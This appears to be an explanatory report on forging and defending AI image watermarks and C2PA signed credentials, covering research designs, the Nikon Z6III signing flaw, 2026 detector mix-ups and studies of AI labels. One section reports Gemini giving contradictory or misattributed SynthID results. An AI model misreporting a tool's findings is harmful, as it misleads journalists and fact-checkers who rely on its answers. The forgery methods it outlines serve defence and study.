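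Wang and colleagues prove that people without the key cannot distinguish the marked pictures from unmarked ones, provided that the same is true of the underlying watermark. They note that other researchers have found weaknesses in PRC at practical settings. Their proof doesn't cover the rejection of forgeries, which depends on keeping the summary network secret and preventing forgers from querying the detector. When they simulated a forger who had obtained the network, the detector accepted up to 83 per cent of the forgeries. An additional check reduced this to zero, but they didn't test the check against forgers who knew about it.

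Any loss of picture quality was too small to measure. Tripwire-WM accepted at least 99 per cent of genuine marked pictures, and at least 85 per cent after blurring, compression and other changes. Generating each picture twice increased the time from 3 to 6 seconds.

At most 1 per cent of the genuine pictures caused a false alert, whether or not they had been through such changes. An earlier alarm called G-Cos did far worse, flagging more than 95 per cent of blurred genuine pictures. Even a rate below 1 per cent could produce too many false alerts for a busy service. If a detector checked a million genuine marked pictures a day and wrongly reported 0.5 per cent, the owner would receive 5,000 false alerts a day. If it also caught 100 forgeries a day, about 98 per cent of the alerts would be false.

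A correct alert also identifies the picture the forger copied the mark from. The owner could look up the account that generated that picture, which would raise the likely penalty for a forger who used their own account. A forger who took somebody else's AI picture from the internet would be harder to find. In either case, the owner could start changing keys or warning platforms after the first detected forgery, which would keep *N* low.

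Tripwire-WM exists only in the paper. SynthID for images could not adopt it directly, because its encoder receives a finished picture and has no control over the starting noise. Tripwire-WM also assumes that forgers cannot make queries, but Google's public detector would let them.

### Marks that anyone can check

If the detector is secret, the public has to trust whoever runs it. Ordinary digital signatures avoid this by using a secret key to sign and a public one to check. According to Cao and colleagues, GS++ can carry such a signature inside the watermark, together with a user's identity. Wang and colleagues point out that the signature covers the embedded message but not the picture, so it remains valid when someone copies the whole watermark.

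Text can avoid this problem because a signature can cover the words themselves. Wang and colleagues describe a text watermark called Bileve that flags tampering when the mark is present but the signature doesn't match. The drawback is that Bileve changes how the model selects words.

For images, Ko and Kim propose PP-Mark. The generator combines its secret key with the prompt, the model's identity and other settings to calculate a public number. That number determines the hidden pattern, so anyone can work out what pattern to expect and score a picture against it. The generator also issues a receipt containing a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the public number came from the secret key and that the recorded pattern follows from the number, without revealing the key. The proof also ties the receipt to the exact pixels of one picture.

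To save time, the proof examines only 32 of the 1,000 recorded positions in the pattern, chosen by a calculation that depends on the picture. If *q* positions break the rules, the chance that the proof misses all of them is at most

(1 − *q*/1,000)³².

The chance is about 1 per cent with 125 bad positions and about 72 per cent with only 10. Ko and Kim's security theorem covers a single attempt by a forger who lacks the key and has fixed the picture and pattern in advance. It also assumes that the proof system and the cryptographic functions behind it are sound.

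In the experiment that gave forgers the complete detector, PP-Mark accepted 76 per cent of forgeries when it used its score alone and none when it also required a valid receipt. In another test, forgers copied marks onto 100 real photographs, and fewer than 1 per cent of the attempts passed the score check. But the marks came from pictures with other watermarks, so the result is weak evidence of how easily someone could transfer PP-Mark's own pattern.

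Ko and Kim estimate that a receipt takes 17 seconds to create, and it occupies 2.81 megabytes. A more serious drawback is that compressing or resizing a picture changes its pixels, so the receipt no longer matches. The score still recognised 86 to 100 per cent of pictures after compression, blurring, noise or changes in brightness, and 74 to 87 per cent after cropping. But a viewer who sees a re-saved copy on a social network has only the score to go by, and forgers could fool the score.

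The lack of a valid receipt wouldn't help that viewer much either, because a real photograph with a forged AI mark would have none, and neither would a genuine AI picture that the platform had compressed. Ko and Kim acknowledge that an ordinary signature on the picture is a simpler way to show that its pixels haven't changed, if people trust the signer. PP-Mark adds evidence that the generator itself embedded the mark, which would interest an auditor more than a casual viewer. Like Tripwire-WM, it exists only as a research design. Cao and colleagues list public verification among the field's open problems.

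### Limiting access to the detector

Companies can limit how much forgers learn by running the detector on their own servers, giving only brief answers and restricting the number of checks. Gowal and colleagues list query limits among the defences available to Google. Such limits matter more now that anyone can use the SynthID detector, which was open only to trusted testers when they wrote.

Limits on detector use cannot guarantee that forgery will fail, but they can make it harder. Suppose a forger needs 10,000 answers from the detector to develop a method, and each account can make 100 checks a day. This would take 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain in bulk. Google's detector requires users to sign in, which may make bulk access harder.

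Query limits don't stop a forger who can work without the detector. The Bochum researchers' methods required only a marked picture and a substitute generator. A forger using them might still want to check the result before publishing it, but one query would be enough. Limits therefore protect mainly against forgeries that depend on trial and error.

Secrecy may also become harder as more organisations use the watermark. Gowal and colleagues expect social networks and search engines eventually to check most pictures people share. If these companies ran the decoder on their own servers, a leak from any one of them could give forgers the complete detector. If they sent every picture to Google instead, Google would have to process an enormous number of checks. Partners that apply the mark themselves also have pictures from before and after marking, and Gowal and colleagues say these make attacks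 significantly easier.

### Changing the key

An owner who discovers a forgery tool can change the secret key or train a new encoder. If each key marks only some of the pictures, a forger who recovers one key can't automatically forge marks made with the others. Cao and colleagues describe a watermark called WIND that derives many keys from a secret and has a mathematical guarantee of this kind, which assumes the forger has to recover a key. Wang and colleagues note that changing keys does not stop someone from copying the mark of a single picture, because the copied mark is valid under the key used for that picture.

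Using more keys can also cause more innocent errors. If a detector tests *K* keys independently and each test has a probability *r* of finding a mark in an unmarked picture, the chance of at least one false mark is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*K*.

With one key and an error rate of one in a million, a detector that checked a million unmarked pictures would wrongly find a mark in about one of them, but with 1,000 keys it would do so in about 1,000. The owner could make each test stricter, but the detector would then miss more genuine marks in pictures that people had compressed or cropped.

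Changing the encoder has a longer-lasting drawback. Google can update its decoder at any time, but it cannot replace the patterns in pictures people have already downloaded. Gowal and colleagues therefore expect the detector to support several versions of the watermark at once, and they warn that weaknesses in an old version may persist. A forger could keep using an old pattern as long as the detector accepted it.

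Google could stop accepting the old version of the watermark, but billions of AI-generated pictures with genuine marks might then appear unmarked. It could instead show the version's age and warn that forgers had learned to copy it. That would protect photographs taken after the change better than those taken before, because an old mark on a new photograph would look suspicious. On an older photograph, the mark could be genuine or forged, and viewers would have to decide whether to trust it.

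## Forging a signed credential and defending it

A forger can copy a watermark because a detector accepts any picture that carries the right pattern, but can't reuse a signed credential because its signature matches only one exact file. Each fake needs a new signature from a person or device that checkers already trust. In 2025 a Nikon owner got such a signature for an AI-generated picture without breaking any cryptography.

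### From the camera to the checker

Suppose the press photographer takes the picture of the minister with a camera that supports C2PA. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out what happens next. The camera calculates a hash of the picture, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, unlike the fingerprints Google considered, which tolerate small changes. The camera then writes a set of statements, such as its model and the time, and includes the picture's hash among them. It hashes these statements too, lists the resulting hashes in a document called the claim, and signs the claim with a secret key. If anyone later changes the picture or the statements, the hashes no longer match.

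The signature alone shows only that somebody had a particular key. A certificate connects the key to a named signer. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate and signs it with its own key, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. Secure websites and signed PDF files use the same technology (C2PA, 2025).

The camera can also get a signed time-stamp from a separate authority, which proves that the signature existed at a certain time. A photograph signed before the certificate expires will still pass the check afterwards if it has a trusted time-stamp, but otherwise it will stop passing when the certificate expires.

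An editor's software later works through the same steps in reverse:

1. It recalculates the hashes and compares them with the recorded ones.
2. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature.
3. It looks for a chain of certificates that leads to an authority on the trust list.
4. It checks that the certificate was in date when the camera signed.
5. It may ask whether the authority has withdrawn the certificate, for example because somebody stole the key.

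### What a valid signature proves

If the picture passes the check, someone with access to the signer's key signed this exact file, and nobody has changed it since. The statements in the credential may still be false. Under C2PA's specification, checkers establish whether the record is intact and belongs to the file, but do not judge whether the record is "good" or "bad".

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the scene was real. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of two actors with an envelope, or of a screen showing an AI-generated minister. OpenAI similarly warns that its checking page can confirm that an image came from OpenAI's tools, but not that the image is accurate or in the right context.

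The editor therefore has to judge the picture largely by how much they trust its signer.

### Cheaper ways than breaking the cryptography

A forger can get a false credential in several ways without breaking any cryptography, and the table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest. C2PA states in its FAQ that faking credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards, "an infeasible task with today's technology". That may be true of altering a signed file without detection.

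| Method | What the forger needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting the Content Credentials icon onto a picture | Any image editor | Viewers who check the file itself |
| Photographing a fake on a screen | A camera that signs, and a good screen | Close inspection of the picture |
| Leaving AI out of the record | A program that signs what its user tells it | Comparing the credential with the watermark |
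| Exploiting a fault in a camera or program | Knowledge of the fault | Software updates; withdrawing certificates |
| Stealing a key | Access to a device or service that holds one | Secure hardware; withdrawing certificates |
| Working out a key from public information | A mathematical breakthrough | New signature algorithms |

The pasted icon might convince people scrolling through a feed, but a picture editor would probably open the file and find no credential.

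*Media Integrity and Authentication* describes an attack that could fool the editor. Someone generates a picture, takes a screen capture to remove its marks, adds a statement that a camera took it, and signs the result with a certificate stolen from a device. The editor's software can reject the picture if the device's owner has noticed and reported the theft. Otherwise, the credential looks like any other.

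A forger may not have to steal the key. The owner of a personal computer can usually alter any program on it, including one that writes credentials. Many computers have a chip that stops people copying a key, but according to Microsoft's researchers, little stops an unauthorised program from using the key without copying it.

### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. The company intended the service mainly for media organisations and for creators who needed a high level of trust. It still classed the feature as a beta, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

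A photographer, Adam Horshack, found the fault within about a week. The Z6III has a multiple-exposure mode that combines several pictures into one. The camera would accept a picture from another camera without a certificate and sign the combined image as if it had taken every picture in it. Later that month, Horshack got the Z6III to sign an exact copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

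The signature on the pug picture was mathematically correct, and the hash matched the file. Horshack had exploited the camera's failure to check where the picture came from, without extracting the key from the camera.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. New cameras could no longer get certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. Nikon then emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that credentials on existing photographs "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

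Honest owners lost the proof for every photograph they had signed, because nothing in a credential distinguished their photographs from one made with Horshack's method. They had adopted the service early and used it properly, but received only an apology. Photographers who heard about this may reasonably wait longer before relying on the next signing service.

Many checkers still accepted the forgeries. Horshack found that the available tools did not check for withdrawn certificates by default. When he turned the check on, his pictures failed. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images. Horshack asked the developers of one widely available tool to make the check automatic, a change Nikon could not make itself. In late September, Nikon had still not restarted the service and promised an announcement once it had fixed the fault.

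### Withdrawing a certificate quickly

Version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA published three months after the Nikon case, still allows software to skip checking online whether a certificate has been withdrawn, because the check can reveal which file somebody is examining. A journalist examining a leaked picture of a minister, for example, may not want anyone to know.

A camera can fetch a recent notice that its certificate is good and store it in the file, which reduces the need for online checks later. C2PA recommends this but doesn't require it. The notice helps less when a key theft hasn't been discovered, because the thief can sign a fake and include a genuine notice, which the editor's software may accept without going online.

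The rules still accept a photograph's signature if it has a trusted time-stamp from before the withdrawal took effect. If a photographer's key were stolen in June, the signatures on time-stamped pictures from May would therefore still count. This couldn't have helped Nikon's customers, because the signing feature had been faulty since its first day.

Quick withdrawal makes forgery more expensive because the forger gets fewer fakes out of each stolen key or discovered fault. But it works only on viewers whose software notices. Let *r* be the share of viewers with such software, *V* what a forger gains if everyone believes a fake, and *v* the cost of signing one more. If the remaining viewers still believe the signature, another forgery pays as long as

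(1 − *r*)*V* > *v*.

With *V* at €100 and *v* at €1, forging pays until 99 per cent of viewers have software that checks. At 90 per cent, the forger still gains €10 for each euro spent. Default settings therefore matter a lot, especially on large platforms, where most people would see the picture and few would change a setting.

### Deciding who can sign

C2PA's conformance programme is meant to keep out unreliable signers. A company must submit its product for evaluation before the product can receive a signing certificate under the programme. C2PA publishes a list of products that pass and sets rules for the certificate authorities. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it had joined the list.

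Before the programme, C2PA used an interim trust list, which it froze on 1 January 2026. If a device signed with a certificate from that list before the certificate expired, the signature will always count as valid under the old rules. C2PA encourages developers to have their software distinguish these signatures from those made under the programme. Like old versions of a watermark, old credentials will stay in circulation for years.

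Evaluating products suits the honesty condition fairly well, because the manufacturer bears most of the cost and a photographer pays almost nothing extra per picture. But a forger doesn't have to pass the evaluation either, and can buy a camera that has passed it. The programme raises the cost of forgery only to the extent that approved products are hard to misuse.

Secure hardware could make them harder to misuse. A secure enclave is a protected part of a device that holds the key and runs the signing program where the owner can't alter it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* concludes that credentials from an ordinary offline camera or recorder can't give high confidence without a secure enclave. Phones are the easiest to secure, since Android and iOS can already detect whether the owner has broken the system's protections. Personal computers are the hardest, and securing them would mean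 redesigning most editing programs.

The enclave also has to verify the source of the picture it signs. Protecting the key would not have stopped Horshack, who gave the Z6III a picture from outside the camera and let it sign as usual. A camera would have to protect the whole path from its sensor to the signature. Even then, somebody could photograph a fake picture displayed on a screen.

Because devices differ so much in security, C2PA has begun to record security levels in signing certificates. If viewers see these levels, they could distinguish a newsroom with well-protected cameras from someone with an ordinary laptop, which a valid-or-invalid result doesn't let them do. In January 2026, Microsoft's researchers noted that C2PA had not yet decided how to display the levels and that platforms might each handle them differently.

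The same researchers suggest showing the public only high-confidence results. This would protect viewers from many weak credentials, but it would also hide the credentials of some honest witnesses, such as people who film abuses during an internet shutdown and have only a cheap phone. The researchers acknowledge this problem and call for secure local signing to become widely available.

### When the credential and the watermark disagree

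Checkers can also compare a picture's two hidden marks, the watermark in its pixels and its signed credential. A picture may carry a watermark from an AI generator while its credential records only ordinary editing. Each mark passes its own test, so a viewer who checks only one would miss the conflict.

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues generated 500 images, added a watermark from Meta's research tools, and signed them with a record that named a photo editor and left out the field that discloses AI. C2PA's rules permit this omission. The researchers call the result an "authenticated fake", and they propose a check that reads the watermark and the signed record together.

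| Credential | AI watermark | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None, or invalid | Not found | Almost anything, including most genuine photographs |
| None, or invalid | Found | AI made or edited the picture, or someone forged the watermark |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | An honestly marked AI picture |
| Valid, doesn't mention AI | Not found | A genuine photograph, or a fake without a readable watermark |
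| Valid, doesn't mention AI | Found | A false credential, a forged watermark or a detector error |

The check sorted all 3,500 test files correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or degraded like a screenshot before signing. Accidental conflicts should also be very rare, because the detector required at least 192 of the watermark's 256 bits to be right. If the bits it reads from an unmarked picture are random, fewer than one such picture in a trillion would pass.

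The perfect score shows that software can read two marks and detect a conflict between them. That is useful, but the score doesn't show that software can tell which mark is false, because every picture in the test was AI-generated, including those that stood in for genuine photographs. Nemecek and colleagues also made their own certificate, so a C2PA checker would have reported the signer as untrusted. To get a trusted signature, a forger would need an approved program that signs images without checking whether they are AI-generated.

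The order of the marks can help show which is false. Adding a watermark changes the pixels, so a forger who puts one on a signed photograph invalidates the credential. If a file has both a valid camera credential and an AI watermark, the watermark was already there when the camera signed. Unless the detector made an error, the camera probably signed a picture it hadn't taken, as the Z6III did.

A credential from an editing program is harder to interpret. The minister's friends could copy an AI watermark onto the genuine photograph, open it in an approved editor and save it with a new, valid signature. The check would report a conflict between the watermark and the credential, and the friends would want people to conclude that the picture is an authenticated fake. The newspaper's best answer would be to produce the original file, which has its camera credential and no watermark.

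Some fakes would also get through without any conflict. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey that found adequate watermarks in only 38 per cent of AI image generators. A forger can use one of the other generators, remove the watermark, or photograph the fake on a screen, which defeated SynthID in the European Broadcasting Union's test.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* goes through 60 combinations of results for the credential, the watermark and a fingerprint database, and finds 20 that deserve high confidence. In 16 of them, the file has an intact credential from a trusted signer, and the software accepts it whatever the watermark shows. In the other four, the credential is missing or doesn't match the file, but the watermark contains a reference number that leads to a stored credential that matches. This check could expose an attacker who replaced a picture's true credential with a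 false one.

That procedure would accept an authenticated fake from a trusted signer, because it stops checking once it finds a valid credential. Microsoft's researchers assumed that the company had generated and signed the picture on its own secure servers, where a false record is less likely. For pictures from cameras and personal computers, it seems safer to read the watermark as well.

A recovered credential could also help against the tablecloth trick. It can include a small copy of the original photograph and mark the part that AI changed, so viewers could see that the envelope of cash was in the original. The friends would probably delete the credential before posting the picture, so it helps if the watermark can lead viewers to another copy of the credential.

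### New weaknesses in cryptography

All these defences assume that nobody can work out a secret key from the public one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased AI models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Those standards are designed to withstand future quantum computers and rest on different mathematics.

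The two companies named no algorithms, so their statement does not show that C2PA credentials are vulnerable. Version 2.3 of C2PA's specification allows certificates to use three families of signature (RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519), none of which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Version 2.4 was available by April 2026, when DLF (2026), an association of digital libraries, linked to it.

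The next month, a technical standard by Prorock and Steele (2026), *ML-DSA for JSON Object Signing and Encryption (JOSE)*, specified how to use one of NIST's post-quantum signatures in the format C2PA already uses for its signatures. That removes one obstacle, but C2PA does not appear to have published a date for the change. Yet Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, and OpenAI, which sits on its steering committee, have both urged organisations to speed up the move "as soon as possible" by signing Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

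If someone did break an algorithm that C2PA allows, it would become easier to forge credentials from every signer who used it, and the forger would need no camera or stolen key. Withdrawing certificates would give little protection unless the replacement keys used a different algorithm, because the forger could work out the new keys too. Time-stamps are signatures as well, so a forger who broke the algorithm behind them could also make a new fake appear years old.

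Older photographs would then need separate protection. C2PA already lets people add a time-stamp to a file after it is signed. Once its rules accept post-quantum signatures, a news agency could add a stronger time-stamp to each picture in its archive to prove that the original signature existed before the break. It would have to do this before forgers could use the weakness, because after that a new forgery could be given the same kind of time-stamp.

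## What false marks do to people's trust

People can forge marks, but the wrong or disputed results that journalists reported in 2026 seem to have had more ordinary causes, such as software faults. People who see a wrong result rarely know what caused it, so they may still lose trust in the mark.

### Four cases from 2026

In January 2026 the White House posted a picture on X of an activist, Nekima Levy Armstrong, crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the Secretary of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem, had posted a photograph of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how reporters uploaded the White House's file, a cropped and re-saved copy of it, and Noem's photograph to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which can run the SynthID detector. Gemini's output indicated that Google's AI had probably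 made or changed the first two, and that Noem's picture appeared to be the original. The Intercept reported this as confirmation that the White House had posted a doctored image.

Google then told the reporters that it could not reproduce the result. When the reporters tried again, Gemini did not mention SynthID and called the White House picture "an authentic photograph". It also described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fits Noem's photograph but not the White House picture. Less than an hour later, Gemini responded that SynthID had found the picture was not made with Google's AI.

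The picture was almost certainly doctored. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene, said she had not been crying, and the White House did not dispute this. "The memes will continue," a spokesperson replied. But the reporters could not determine whether the file contained a SynthID watermark. Gemini's first answer may have been a false alarm, or its later answers may have missed a real watermark. Google never explained why the answers differed.

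In July, the fact-checking website Lead Stories traced a fault in Gemini more precisely, finding that it could repeat one file's watermark result for the next file in the same chat. In *Warning*, Schenk describes a test with an AI picture, a video that Gemini made from it, a real photograph and a real video. He opened four chats, uploaded one file in each and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark. He then uploaded a real file if the first was AI-made, or an AI-made file if the first was real, and asked again. Gemini made the error in all four chats, and colleagues got the same error with other files. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the problem, and the website's own tests appeared to confirm this.

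The same month, the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in a picture that had spread on Reddit and X. It showed Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes and apparently in distress. McConnell had gone into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had largely stayed out of public view since. The Next Web called the detection SynthID's first major success outside testing.

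In October, two weeks after Google opened its detector to everyone, Full Fact reported that the tool had flagged five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said they had not used AI. They could be wrong, since a politician may not know what an assistant's phone did to a photo. But Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that the tool was at least part of the problem.

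### Forgery and other causes

A wrong or misleading AI result can arise in four ways, and the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | What happens | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Someone deliberately puts a false mark on the file | The mark's owner, for example by changing the watermark |
| Detector error | The detector finds a mark that isn't there, or misses one that is | The detector's developer |
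| Misreporting | The detector works, but a chatbot gives the user a different answer | The chatbot's developer |
| Light AI editing | The mark is accurate, but people take a real photograph for a complete fake | Whoever words the result or label |

Lead Stories almost certainly found misreporting, because the answers changed with the order of the files. The Intercept's contradictory answers could have come from the detector, the chatbot or both. A detector error is the best explanation for Full Fact's five pictures, though light editing could explain some of them. McConnell's picture carried a true mark.

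None of the four cases is a confirmed forgery, and there seems to be no confirmed case of someone copying a hidden AI watermark onto a real photograph to discredit it. Horshack's Nikon pictures carried forged source marks, but he made them to expose a fault. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that such forgery is rare, because a successful forged watermark would look like a genuine one. If someone exposed a forgery, the owner might at first take it for a detector error.

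Detector errors are a bigger problem for tools that guess from a picture's appearance instead of reading a mark. The chief executive of one such service, ZeroGPT, told NewsGuard in May 2026 that resizing and compression could get real images flagged as AI. He said news pictures from conflict zones often have unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, which could cause the same error. Another service, ScamAI, advertises an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. If that rate held for genuine photographs, the tool would wrongly flag about 47 in every 1,000.

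Chatbots can also give a wrong verdict without running a detector. In the first five months of a trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in chatbots' answers about false claims online. Most of the models it asked described an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real.

Light editing is harder to classify because it involves no technical fault. MSPoweruser's *Google Photos' SynthID AI labels on AI content* explains that Google adds SynthID to real photographs that people edit with Magic Editor's generative feature, although the detector may miss very small edits. A politician who used the feature to remove a litter bin from the background could end up with a marked photograph of a real event. Someone could use the tablecloth trick to produce the same kind of mark on purpose.

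Viewers deciding whether to trust a mark need to consider the total share of false marks, whether forgery or software faults caused them. But in the model of forgers and viewers, forgers give up when too few viewers believe the mark, while software faults continue regardless. If faults alone pushed the share of false marks above the trust threshold, viewers would do best to ignore the mark until the faults were fixed. If faults stayed below the threshold, forgeries would rise only until the two together reached it. With a threshold of 20 per cent and faults behind 5 per cent of marks, forgeries would level off at 15 per cent.

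### Do labels lower belief in true content?

People who see a label usually have only a few words beside a picture, not a detector result. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful experiment on how they react. The 1,354 participants were recruited online, about half in the United States and half in the European Union. Each saw 24 simulated social media posts and said whether each post's claim was true and how confident they were.

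Twelve posts had AI-generated pictures and twelve had human-made ones, and in each set six claims were true and six false. One group saw no labels. A second saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI picture and on no others. A third saw the label on only eight of the AI pictures, and also on four of the human-made ones.

People tended to treat a label as a sign that the claim was false, rather than as a reason to think harder about only the labelled posts or about every post. The table compares both groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

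| Picture | Claim | Example of a question | Correct answers when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Did a migrant mob storm a hospital in Birmingham? | More |
| AI-generated | True | Will Lady Gaga appear in the second season of *Wednesday*? | Fewer |
| Human-made | False | Has someone seen an unknown species in Chernobyl? | Fewer |
| Human-made | True | Did people try to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington? | No clear change |

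An AI label lowered belief in true claims. People found false claims more credible when they came with an unlabelled human-made picture, but human-made pictures did not measurably raise belief in true claims.

The effects were small. People correctly rejected a false claim with an AI picture 84.9 per cent of the time if the picture had a label and 82.1 per cent if it didn't. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones, on a scale where zero means guessing, and found an average of 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Someone with no bias towards either answer would be right about 59 per cent of the time at the first score and 58 per cent at the second. Labels didn't change how inclined people were to answer "false" overall.

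The slight harm comes partly from the study's design. In every group that saw labels, exactly half the labelled posts made true claims, so the labels were no help in judging whether a claim was true, and the best strategy was to ignore them. On a real platform, AI pictures might accompany false claims more often than photographs do, in which case relying on the label would help. The true claims with AI pictures were also partly artificial, because the researchers could not find enough real examples and rewrote captions to make them true.

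Earlier studies had broadly similar results, with some exceptions. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that an AI label reduced trust in news headlines even when the headline was true or a person had written it, because readers assumed AI had written the whole article. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels lowered belief in AI-generated pictures, but they tested only misleading pictures, so their study couldn't show how labels affect honest posts.

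These studies mostly used volunteers from online panels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) instead used a random sample designed to represent British adults, half of whom saw an article labelled as AI-generated. That half rated the article less accurate than the others did, but the label had limited other effects.

A label may lower someone's opinion of a text without making it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. An argument can be good whoever wrote it, so readers had less reason to care about its origin.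 A photograph of a bribe is evidence only if the bribe happened in front of a camera, so people may react more strongly to a label on a photograph.

### Do wrong labels reduce trust in later ones?

In the group with wrong labels, a third of the labels were on human-made pictures and a third of the unlabelled pictures were AI-generated. People in this group still relied on the labels. When an AI-generated picture had no label, they were more likely to believe the claim, true or false, than people who saw the same picture correctly labelled.

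The false labels on human-made pictures had no clear effect, although the results leaned in the expected direction. Each person saw only two such labels on true claims and two on false ones, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. An older experiment is more relevant to deliberate forgery. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Hameleers and Marquart found that maliciously assigned misinformation labels could make authentic content less credible. Those labels marked the content as false, which is a stronger accusation than saying that AI made it.

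People expect to be less forgiving of wrong labels than the survey suggests. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five online discussions with 18 people before the survey, and many said they would lose confidence in labels if they saw wrong ones. Some could accept an occasional mistake, while one person wanted "zero error". A few were surprised to learn that a real photograph could get an AI label. Half were more worried about missing labels on AI pictures than about false ones, partly because a few thought a false label would be easier to disprove with other photographs of the same event. One group worried that false labels on historic photographs could make people doubt events such as the Holocaust.

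The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Participants in the survey weren't told after each post whether its label was right, and most finished in about ten minutes, so they had little chance to discover that the labels were unreliable. The survey shows that people use labels they have no strong reason to doubt. It doesn't show that they would keep using them after learning that some were wrong.

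### The liar's dividend

Someone who wants to discredit a real recording may not need a false mark. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people get from dismissing real evidence as fake once everyone knows convincing fakes exist. The minister could simply say AI made the photograph of the envelope.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. People read about or watched real misconduct by politicians, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. After written reports, these false denials won the politician more support than silence or an apology. They mostly failed against video, though that result may not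 last because AI video has become far more convincing since the study. The denials did not lower people's general trust in the media.

There is less evidence from outside of surveys. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) studied public replies to two tweets in Sudan. One contained a deepfake. In the other, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol alleged that opponents had used AI and publicly available samples of his voice to fabricate footage. Replies to Ardol's tweet showed less trust and more uncertainty than replies to the deepfake tweet, and some people replied that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake. But two tweets by different people are too few to show how well such denials usually work.

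Source marks should make a false denial harder for recordings that carry them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a calculation: the chance, from a voter's point of view, that a genuine recording is fake. Let *p* be the share of recordings that are synthetic, *k* the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature, *d* the chance that a detector flags a synthetic recording, and *e* the chance that it wrongly flags a genuine one. If no fake has a valid signature, an unsigned recording that the detector doesn't flag is genuine with probability

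(1 − *p*)(1 − *k*)(1 − *e*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *k*)(1 − *e*) + *p*(1 − *d*)].

The liar's dividend is the probability that a recording the detector has not flagged is synthetic. Suppose that 10 per cent of recordings are synthetic and that the detector flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of genuine ones. If nobody signs recordings, the dividend is about 2 per cent. If 90 per cent of genuine recordings are signed, the dividend on the remaining unsigned ones rises to 19 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this increase as a penalty for not signing. A witness whose cheap phone cannot sign recordings would face that penalty without having had a choice. The dividend on signed recordings would be zero only if nobody could forge a signature, and Horshack's pictures show that forgery is possible.

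A false AI mark helps the liar much more. With the same numbers and no signatures, a recording that the detector flags has a 64 per cent chance of being synthetic. If the detector wrongly flags only one genuine recording in 1,000, that chance rises to 99 per cent. Better detectors make a forged mark more convincing, unless viewers allow for forgery. A denial that fails against video might succeed if the minister could invite everyone to check the file with Google's tool. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor the Sudanese study tested denials backed by a detector.

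### Fact-checkers and platforms as receivers

Fact-checkers and platforms are receivers too. They are few, but one wrong judgement by them can reach millions of people. They also handle the disputed pictures, where a forged mark would be most useful to the forger. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked by October.

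Fact-checkers generally treat an AI mark as one piece of evidence. Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, examined a video with a visible logo from Veo, Google's video generator. It noted that anyone could add such a logo to an authentic video, and looked for confirmation in Google's image search, which also identified the clip as made with Google AI. In Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march*, the picture had a SynthID watermark, but it had also been online since at least February, so it could not have shown the march in May even if the watermark had been wrong.

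Full Fact checked four videos of Muslims praying in British streets and found SynthID watermarks in both the pictures and the sound. Marks in both are somewhat stronger evidence that the videos were AI-generated than a mark in just one, because someone who had only retouched a real video would be less likely to replace its soundtrack too.

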